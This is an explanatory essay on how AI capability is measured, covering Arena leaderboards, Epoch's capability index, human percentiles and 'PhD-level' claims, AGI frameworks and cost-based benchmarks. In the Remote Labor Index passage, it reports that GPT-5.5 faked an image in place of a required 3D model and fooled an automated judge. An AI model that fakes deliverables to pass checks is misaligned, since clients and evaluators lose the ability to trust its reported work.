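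In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied data on two million contests and found that companies could test many unreleased versions of a model in private, then publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of many scores is on average too high. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena.

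To see how much this matters, they entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between those. In simulations, testing 10 or 20 variants raised the best score by roughly 50 to 100 points.

Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and that the simulated gains depended on a spread between variants that Singh and colleagues had picked arbitrarily. Arena calculated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in. The figure is plausible if luck is the only cause. A rating from 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models should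 be rated about 14 points too high.

The simulated gains are larger because the simulated variants really differ in how much voters like them. New votes remove luck but not that difference. If a company picks a variant for its appeal to Arena's voters, the variant's rating is accurate on Arena, but it may have no such lead elsewhere.

A training experiment supports the same conclusion. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share from Arena from zero to 70% increased the win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Against a fixed opponent, that is a gain of about 200 Elo points, but the models improved little on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge. This is a fair reason to doubt that the gain on Arena itself would be the same size, though Singh and colleagues note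 that results on ArenaHard and Arena correlate closely.

Access to such data was unequal. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement can damage the ratings because models that never meet can be compared only through a chain of shared opponents, and the prompts may have changed by the time newer models arrive.

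Arena has since changed some of this. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, was last updated in April 2026. Arena now marks the score of a model tested before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. It also publishes a list of retired models and reweights votes to correct for showing some models more often than others. But companies can still test several variants and keep the results of the rejected ones private. Willison had criticized Arena's first response for ignoring this point. He argued that the hidden scores would show how consistently a company builds good models. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score.

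Ratings can also shift when Arena changes its procedure in good faith. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since May 2026 the ratings have included votes from ordinary chats that Arena turned into contests partway through. The prompts in these chats are longer and harder and involve more coding. Voters favored the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies had an advantage, so Arena added terms to the Bradley-Terry formula to adjust for both effects.

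Arena's separate leaderboard for agents, launched in June 2026, also uses signs of success or failure in users' sessions, such as file downloads and retries. One of its scores originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Models that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, so in September Arena changed the score to cover every reply it could judge. A 20-point rise in a rating between two dates can therefore reflect new voters, new prompts or a new rule as well as a better model.

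### Benchmarks as opponents

Votes are unnecessary if the opponent is a test. A model that answers half the questions has odds of 1 to 1 against the benchmark, and one that answers a third has odds of 1 to 2. Epoch AI compares this to rating chess puzzles as well as chess players. Its Capabilities Index, or ECI, predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{slope} \times (\text{capability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

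A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is what separates this formula from Elo's, because every benchmark has its own. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
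| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

An extra Elo point always adds the same amount to the log-odds, but an extra ECI point adds 0.08 on one of these benchmarks and 0.21 on the other.

A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, started with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, then adjusted them to minimize the squared errors in the predicted scores. It used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each model and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify for the index.

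The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The paper set the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two values have no margin of error. If new data showed that GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was larger than Epoch AI had thought, both would keep their values and the other models' scores would change.

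Indexes with the same name may have different units. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added many of its own benchmarks. According to a third-party summary, its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

### How well the index fits

A single number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, this number explained on average 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. It also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, while scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, explained 75%. Choosing a different benchmark to fix the scale made little difference.

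The paper also examines whether companies train for the benchmarks they advertise. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers report than on those they don't, a difference of about an eighth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, so this is weak evidence either way.

Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The paper accepts that one number can't capture such differences. Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160.

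None of these checks establishes that the steps are equal. In the paper, a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted slightly better than the S-shaped curve, explaining 86.8% of the variation instead of 86.4%. Choosing between them changes the size of a step. Going from 50% to 73% takes the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 95% on the S-shaped curve, but more than three times as much on the straight line.

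The index also did not match many people's impressions of OpenAI's models. It put GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61, so the second jump was about 1.6 times the first, although many people had found it less impressive. The paper suggests that the releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual, or that the estimate for GPT-3 is unreliable because few old scores exist. Lewis thinks the mismatch needs no explanation, because the sizes of the gaps come from the assumptions of the model behind the index and there is no reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

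### Where the equal steps come from

Lewis compares ECI to IQ. Classical IQ tests rank people and then spread the ranks along a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 115 to 130 by definition. In ECI, the S-shaped curve determines which steps are equal.

Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, since a different one would change the gaps between individual models but not the broad picture. The bigger problem is that people design benchmarks around current models. A test that all models pass or all models fail is useless for comparing them, so designers aim for what the best models can partly do. Suppose a new model raises the best score on a benchmark from 27% to 73%. That is a gain of 25 ECI points with WeirdML's slope, but under 10 with ARC-AGI's. If capability grew more slowly while new benchmarks became steeper, benchmark scores could keep rising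 at the same pace.

The fitting procedure is meant to separate the two by estimating each slope from all the models tested on the benchmark. This works only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape after shifting and stretching. Mokken scaling, a method from psychometrics, doesn't need that assumption, but it gives only a ranking.

The choice of benchmarks also determines what the index measures. Adding many difficult coding tests would raise the scores of models that are good at coding. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

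Epoch AI calls ECI linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But it also says that a single value means nothing by itself, and that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to ECI. The index costs little to produce because it uses existing results. It can compare models that never took the same test, including models from before and after a benchmark reached its ceiling. Readers who find the number too abstract can convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

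This strongly supports using the index, but gives weaker support for trusting its steps over long distances. Between about 30% and 70%, the S-shaped curve is close to a straight line, so two models that score in that range on many of the same benchmarks will be about the same distance apart on either curve. Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-5 requires a chain of benchmarks, and errors in the slopes add up along the chain. It is reasonable to say that one recent upgrade was much larger than another, but it remains an assumption that steps of the same size at 100 and at 140 are "equally impressive".

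### The equal-slope model

A stricter model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives every question the same slope:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{ability} - \text{difficulty}$$

One more unit of ability then multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.7 on every question. Apart from chance variation, the gap between two models is the same whichever questions they answer, and the order of difficulty of the questions is the same for every model. ECI has neither property. In the earlier table, WeirdML is the easier benchmark for a model at 140 and the harder one for a model at 150.

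The Rasch model thus gives the index the same kind of equal steps as Elo, but real questions differ in slope, so the designer has to discard those that don't fit. A good fit to the remaining questions is weak evidence for the model, because the designer selected them to fit. The discarded questions may also have tested the most useful skills.

Joel Michell, a critic of psychological measurement, has argued that the equal steps of the Rasch model depend on an element of chance in who succeeds, and would vanish if the questions were perfect. If each question had a sharp threshold, so that every AI model above it succeeded and every one below it failed, the results would put the models in order but contain no information about the distances between them.

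Even with a perfect fit, the unit would be the odds of correctly answering questions of that kind. Treating those odds as a measure of ability requires a further decision that the data can't settle.

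## Percentiles, grade levels and "PhD-level" claims

Elo ratings and capability indexes compare AI models with one another. Most people would rather know how a model compares with a person, so developers announce results as "90th percentile", "college level" or "PhD-level". Each label depends on a reference population, the group of people used to define it.

To get a percentile, an evaluator chooses a population, finds out how its members scored on a test, gives the model the same test, and reports the percentage who scored lower than the model. The percentile can depend as much on the choice of population as on the model's score.

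### The bar exam

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. The report put this at about the 90th percentile, and GPT-3.5's score of 213 at about the 10th.

The organization that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the figure fits a chart for the Illinois exam of February 2019. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time examinees. With other comparison groups, the same answers give very different percentiles:

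| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February examinees | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July examinees | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time examinees | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time examinees who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. On that curve, 31% of first-time examinees score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4's 298. So another 31% passed with a lower score than GPT-4. Since 69% passed in total, GPT-4 outscored 31/69, or 45%, of those who passed.

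The score is also uncertain. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays had no official rubric or training as bar exam graders, and at first they did not grade blind. GPT-4's multiple-choice score also depended on the prompt. It answered 70.9% of the questions correctly with a bare prompt and 79.5% with a prompt that included worked examples, which correspond to the 48th and 82nd percentiles among people who passed.

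The researchers who ran the original test reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* But the comparison with people who passed is more relevant to a law firm, because everyone it could hire as a lawyer has passed. Someone who only wants to track progress could use any of the groups, as long as they use the same one each time.

### Unequal steps and the end of the scale

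The score gain needed to rise one percentile varies across the scale. Many people score near the middle, so a small gain there moves a test-taker past a lot of them. On the bar exam, going from 280 to 290 points moves a first-time examinee up 12 percentiles, while going from 350 to 360 adds only two.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) shows the same effect in simulated contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. From GPT-4o to o1-preview, the Elo rating rose by 450 points and the percentile rose from the 11th to the 62nd. From o1-preview to o1, the rating rose by 415 points, but the percentile rose only from the 62nd to the 89th.

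When people's scores are close together, even a moderate gain can cover almost the whole percentile range. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) compared the two models on a training exam for plastic surgeons. GPT-3.5 answered 51% of the questions correctly, which put it in the 3rd percentile of 1,255 trainees, while GPT-4 answered 78% correctly and reached the 97th.

Percentiles also have an upper limit. GPT-4 got the highest possible mark on the Advanced Placement biology exam, but OpenAI's chart shows this as the 85th percentile because 15% of students get the same mark. On a harder test, the limit is set by the best person in the sample, so a model slightly better than that person gets the same percentile as one that is far better.

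IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so small differences in percentile near the top become large differences in score. About one person in 44 scores above 130, one in 740 above 145 and one in 32,000 above 160. Only one person in eight billion would score above about 195, so a higher IQ would not correspond to any rank among living people. Test designers can't check scores anywhere near that high because they would need to test millions of people to find a few examples.

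A more basic problem is that an IQ score may not predict the same things for a model as it does for a person. Psychologists care how well someone completes a series of shapes because the result helps to predict their performance on many other tasks. A model may also have seen the test questions in training.

### Grade equivalents

School tests often report a grade equivalent. For a fourth-grader, a score of 7.0 in mathematics means only that the child did as well on the fourth-grade test as an average student starting seventh grade would. Parents may conclude that the child has mastered the mathematics taught before seventh grade and could join a seventh-grade class, but the test may not include any fifth- or sixth-grade material. Publishers often have to extrapolate such scores, because few seventh-graders take fourth-grade tests.

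School years are also unequal units. Children's reading improves much more during first grade than during eleventh, so being a year ahead means something different at each age.

Comparing AI models to students at different stages of education can lead to the same mistake. At the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student. He said GPT-5 felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert" in any topic, according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. Altman was describing an impression, and no test of a model's answers could show that the model had mastered everything a student learns at each stage.

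### What "PhD-level" models were tested on

The "PhD-level" label has some basis in test results, mainly from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarizes how people did on it. Experts who had or were working toward a doctorate in the field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting errors they identified afterwards. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even with web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing would give 25%.

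Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Those experts' answers can't serve as a baseline, because the selection guarantees them a score of 100%. OpenAI therefore recruited other people with doctorates. They scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, and o1 scored 78%.

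Much of that lead came from physics. On a single try, o1 got 93% in physics, 69% in biology and 65% in chemistry. OpenAI cautioned that the result showed only that o1 was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve, not that it was more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

A doctorate also certifies that someone has completed original research, usually over several years, and defended it before experts. This requires finding a question worth asking, noticing when an experiment has gone wrong and deciding which results to trust. Multiple-choice questions with known answers test little of this. Designing an evaluation is closer to a research student's normal work, and as noted earlier, METR found none of the models' designs useful.

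In other ways, the label now understates what models can do. No single doctorate makes someone an expert in physics, chemistry and biology at once. Models have also contributed to computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which few people with doctorates in mathematics could do. "PhD-level" would cover both such a model and one that barely beats the experts on GPQA.

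### Abilities that go together in people

Employers can learn a lot from one exam because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as the psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that a single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests, and that it helps predict how they do at work.

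AI models' scores also rise together. In Krakauer's data, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, partly because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. On four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 onward. The last group contained only four models, so the decline is weak evidence that models are becoming more specialized.

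Even a correlation of 90% between benchmarks would not justify treating a model like a person with the same score. A bar exam doesn't test whether an examinee can count the chairs in a room or remember last week's conversation, because everyone who takes it can. Calling a model "lawyer-level" implies that it has these untested abilities too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the capabilities of current AI "jagged", because systems excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern in several systems, which were strong in factual memory and language but weak in planning and in understanding that hidden objects still exist.

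### Easy questions that experts' rivals miss

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that need no special knowledge. One task is to count the mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers wrote questions that at least one model had failed, and several variants of each. They kept a group only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. After further checks, 544 questions remained, in 136 groups of one original and three variants.

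The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. By this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 91% on a single try to 63%, partly because it refused to answer some questions.

These results don't show that people are more reliable. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower score than the best models got on the full set, and nobody asked them to answer 16 times. If their mistakes were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time. We also can't use the failure rates to estimate how often models miss easy questions in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for questions that models miss.

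More importantly, different questions were hard for people and for models. People were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions (76%, compared with 98% for models) and most accurate on questions about images (84%, compared with 83% for models). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Models almost always solved the logical deductions that people found hardest, but were relatively poor at counting objects, which people found easy.

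The way the researchers chose questions may explain part of this reversal. To make a model fail at mathematics, they may have had to write more laborious questions, which people also get wrong more often. But even among the final questions, models did slightly worse on those that all four people had solved (89%) than on those that one person had missed (93%). An employer therefore can't assume that a model that is good at the hard parts of a job is also good at the easy parts.

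### Percentile bands and profiles

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" tries to make comparisons with people more precise. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, define these levels by the percentile a system reaches on most non-physical tasks:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
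| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Skilled" means that the comparison includes only people with the relevant skill, so writing in English is measured against fluent, literate adults. The rule is sensible, but someone still has to decide who counts as skilled. On the bar exam alone, GPT-4 would be Expert compared with February examinees, Competent compared with July examinees and below Competent compared with people who passed. Morris and colleagues also acknowledge that classifying systems clearly will require a standard set of tasks, which did not exist when they proposed the levels.

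Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, compares AI with the same population on every ability, a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would take the same tests as the AI, with the same instructions and tools. The AI would get a separate percentile for each of ten abilities, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, so that a high percentile in one wouldn't hide a low one in another. Good tests don't yet exist for all ten, and there are large gaps in attention, learning and social cognition.

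The framework treats a score above the median on all ten abilities as a milestone, and few people would reach it. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. If each pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, one person in 11 would. A system that passed would therefore be more evenly capable than most people. The framework's most demanding profile is the 99th percentile on all ten. Requiring a system to match the best person in the sample would be stricter, but the best score depends heavily on who is in the sample, and its uncertainty is hard to estimate.

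Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, combine ten abilities into one score. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and give each ability up to 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
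| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The table shows what GPT-5 lacked, but the total score is a poor unit. GPT-5's gain in mathematics counts the same as its gain in hearing only because Hendrycks and colleagues gave all ten abilities equal weight. Further progress in mathematics can't raise GPT-5's score, since it already has all 10 points for that ability. A system could also reach 90% without being able to form any lasting memories.

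*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that in people, a severe weakness in one area usually impairs the rest, and considers other ways to combine the scores. A power mean does this with an exponent *p*:

$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *s* is the share of points earned for each ability. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, which is 57% for GPT-5. Lowering *p* gives more weight to weak abilities, so GPT-5's score falls to 49% at *p* = 0.5. It falls to zero as *p* approaches zero, because GPT-5 has no points for storing memories. The test results don't determine which exponent is right.

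*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises Hendrycks and colleagues' definition for specifying its reference population, but notes that the definition doesn't settle whether an ability counts if a model shows it only when prompted.

### Difficulty for the world's population

Another approach is to rate the questions instead of the model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes 18 scales for what a question requires, such as knowledge, attention or reasoning, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. The levels for knowledge correspond roughly to elementary, middle and high school, then undergraduate and graduate study.

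*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* ties these levels to the share *p* of the world's population that would answer correctly:

$$\text{level} = -\log_B p$$

If the base *B* is 10, one person in ten can answer a level-1 question and one in a hundred a level-2 question. Each step divides the number of people who would succeed by the same factor, so the scale doesn't get compressed near the top as percentiles do. But with a base of 10 and eight billion people, only one person would succeed just below level 10, and no one would beyond that.

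Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers started from public test results, such as those of 15-year-olds in the international PISA study. They gave language models a description of the people tested and their success rate on each question, and asked the models to estimate the rate for the whole world. To check the method, they had models predict a full sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as women or younger people. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of reasoning puzzles, but 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. An error of 12 to 16 points makes the estimate useless for a question that only 1% of people can answer, though it matters little for a question that most people can answer.

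The estimates also showed that the original levels were not comparable across abilities. The best-fitting base was about 32 for the volume of material a question involves, 5 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension. Going up two levels would therefore cut the number of people who succeed by a factor of about 1,000 for volume and 25 for knowledge, but hardly change it for comprehension. The researchers propose adjusting the levels so that a step means the same on every scale. After this adjustment, current models rank higher in knowledge, relative to people, than in other abilities.

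These scales help predict AI performance only if questions that are harder for people are also harder for AI. The researchers cite evidence that this is true within simple kinds of task, such as addition and anagrams. Kelly and colleagues found the opposite when they compared different kinds of task. The two findings are compatible, since a longer sum can be harder for both people and models even if all sums are easier for models than counting mugs. Difficulty for people may therefore be a reasonable guide to difficulty for AI within one ability, but it can't justify giving a model a single human level across all abilities.

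## Money: the price, value and cost of the work done

A percentile ranks a model against people but doesn't measure what its work is worth. Dollars seem to measure this, and they have a true zero and can be added across different jobs. But people use "economic value" for at least four amounts, which can differ widely for the same piece of work.

Suppose a café owner needs a logo. A designer would charge $200, and the owner would pay up to $500. An AI model makes an acceptable logo for $5, and the owner spends $45 worth of time writing instructions and checking the result.

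| Amount | For the logo | How people measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the task | $200 | Freelance contracts, or estimated hours times a wage |
| What the buyer would have paid | $500 | Surveys, or experiments with different prices |
| Cost saved against a person | $150 | A person's cost minus the cost of the model, instructions, checking and repairs |
| Developer's revenue | $5 | Company accounts |

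The claim that the AI "did $200 of work" uses a figure 40 times the developer's revenue. The amounts can also move in opposite directions. If competition halves the price of the model, the developer's revenue falls from $5 to $2.50 and the owner's saving rises to $152.50. Revenue is the most reliable of the four amounts because accountants check it, but it includes money from subscriptions that people barely use and depends on how many rivals the developer has.

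### Tests with prices attached

OpenAI researchers built SWE-Lancer (2025) from programming jobs on the freelance site Upwork. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) describes it as more than 1,400 tasks with payouts totaling $1 million, an average of about $700 per task. A model's "earn rate" is the share of that money it would have collected.

Price turned out to be a poor guide to difficulty in SWE-Lancer, where METR found that the success of OpenAI's o1 had no significant correlation with a task's price range. This surprised METR, since SWE-Lancer seems to need much the same skills as other software tests on which longer tasks are harder. Clients may pay more because a job is urgent or because few freelancers want it, and neither makes the code harder to write. A "price horizon", reported in the same way as a time horizon, would work only if better-paid tasks were also harder, so METR recommends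 reporting the earn rate or the plain success rate instead.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), also from OpenAI, calculates prices from wages. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 mostly digital occupations, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based them on their own work. A task's value is its estimated completion time multiplied by the median US hourly wage for the occupation. The mean value is $391 and the median is $147. One task is worth $32,029, about 6% of the value of the whole set, so a total in dollars would depend heavily on a few large tasks.

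Despite the name, GDPval's main result is a win rate. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without being told which is which. When GDPval launched in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the time on a subset of 220 tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version, GDPval-AA, on which Claude Fable 5 ranked first in June 2026 with a score of 1,932. The two results are on different scales, so they can't be compared, and neither is an amount of money.

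*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) prices each project at what the professional who completed it said it had cost. The 240 projects, which include 3D models, videos, floor plans and data analysis, have an average price of $633 and a median of $200. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's.

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the available money ($1,720 of $143,991). Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of the projects, but Grok 4 earned $858 and Sonnet $1,280. Because the agents completed so few projects, a single well-paid one can change how they rank by earnings.

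Success rates have since risen quickly. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Part of the rise since the launch may come from better working conditions for the agents. In the mid-2026 tests, the Center gave them up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticize the first one's work.

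Human time didn't predict success on these projects either. Success rates were flat or slightly higher on projects that had taken people longer, so the Center decided against calculating a time horizon.

### The cost of a right answer

An evaluator can also ask what it costs to get a task done. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of an attempt by its chance of success:

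$$\text{cost-of-pass} = \frac{\text{cost of one attempt}}{\text{chance of success}}$$

A model that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average, so a right answer costs $8. A model that costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time is cheaper, at $6.25 per right answer. This average cost per right answer is called the cost-of-pass, and it is infinite for a model that never succeeds.

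Erol and colleagues also estimated what an expert would charge for each problem, and assumed that a buyer uses whichever is cheaper, the model or the expert. A problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, cost $14.01 on average with GPT-4o available and $2.03 with the reasoning model o3-mini. On two-digit addition, the reasoning model o1 cost about 400 times as much as the small Llama-3.1-8B. The lowest cost of solving hard quantitative problems halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025.

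The formula assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success, which is risky because repeated runs on the same task usually either all succeed or all fail. If a model costs $1 per attempt, always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest, dividing that price by its average success rate gives a cost-of-pass of $2. The true figure is $1 for half the problems and infinite for the others. Erol and colleagues avoid this error by estimating the cost for each problem separately.

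Someone also has to check whether an answer is right, and outside mathematics and programming, checking is often the largest expense. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a professional's work on an average GDPval task costs $361 and that checking a model's answer costs $86. GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per task and beat the professional 39% of the time, so its cost-of-pass is about $2 without checking and $222 with it.

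In practice, people might try the model once and do the task themselves if the answer isn't good enough. The expected cost is then

$$\$0.76 + \$86 + 0.61 \times \$361 \approx \$307$$

which is $54 less than the cost of the professional alone. The saving depends far more on how often the model succeeds than on its price:

| Model | Win rate | Cheaper than a person if nobody checks | One try, then a person | Repeated tries |
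|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 times | 0.90 times | 0.53 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 times | 1.18 times | 1.63 times |

A figure below 1 means that using the model costs more than not using it. Without checking, GPT-4o's figure is eleven times GPT-5's, but using GPT-4o loses money once somebody has to check its answers. If GPT-5 were free, its figure of 1.18 with checking would hardly change, while halving the checking time would raise it to 1.37.

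These estimates understate the model's savings in some ways, since professionals' work also needs review and people learn to write better instructions after a failed attempt. But they also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing answers as catastrophic, which is less than 2% of all its answers. If reviewers missed all of these and each cost $3,000, they would cancel the saving of $54 per task.

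Having another model check the work would be cheaper but isn't yet reliable. When the Center for AI Safety tested an automated judge on the Remote Labor Index, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D. Discovering this required opening the 3D file, and automated judges that struggle with the software may not do that.

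A success rate alone doesn't show whether the AI was cheaper than a freelancer, because the model's own cost also matters on larger projects. The Center allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. If it had always spent the full amount, its 15.8% success rate would have put the cost of each accepted project at $150 / 0.158, or about $950, which is more than the average freelancer's price of $633. The real figure was lower because the Center chose a limit that most projects wouldn't reach.

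### Giving people and machines the same budget

Cost-of-pass suits tasks that are either done or not. Many tasks can always be done a little better for more money, so METR proposed measures that compare curves of results plotted against spending. METR (2026) defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which a person given the same money would achieve the same improvement. The agent does better below that budget, and the person does better above it.

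Suppose a company wants to speed up a program, and its engineers gain 1% for every $2,500 it spends on them. An AI agent makes a few improvements quickly and then finds little more:

| Budget | Engineers' gain | Agent's gain | Engineers' cost for the agent's gain | Human-relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.2% | 0.8% | $2,000 | 4 |
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 1.1% | $2,750 | 2.75 |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% | $3,000 | 1 |
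| $10,000 | 4.0% | 1.3% | $3,250 | 0.3 |

The expenditure horizon is $3,000. The last column gives the cost of reaching a given result with people, divided by the cost of reaching it with the agent. METR calls this ratio the human-relative cost at a fixed score. Here it depends heavily on the score, since people cost four times as much as the agent for a gain of 0.8% but only a third as much for a gain of 1.3%.

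The company should switch from the agent to the engineers after spending about $1,000 of the $3,000, because beyond that point another dollar buys a larger gain from the engineers. By then the agent has produced a gain that would have cost $2,750 from the engineers, so the company has saved $1,750. METR thinks this saving is a somewhat better measure of the agent's economic value than the horizon, but finds it harder to explain and estimate.

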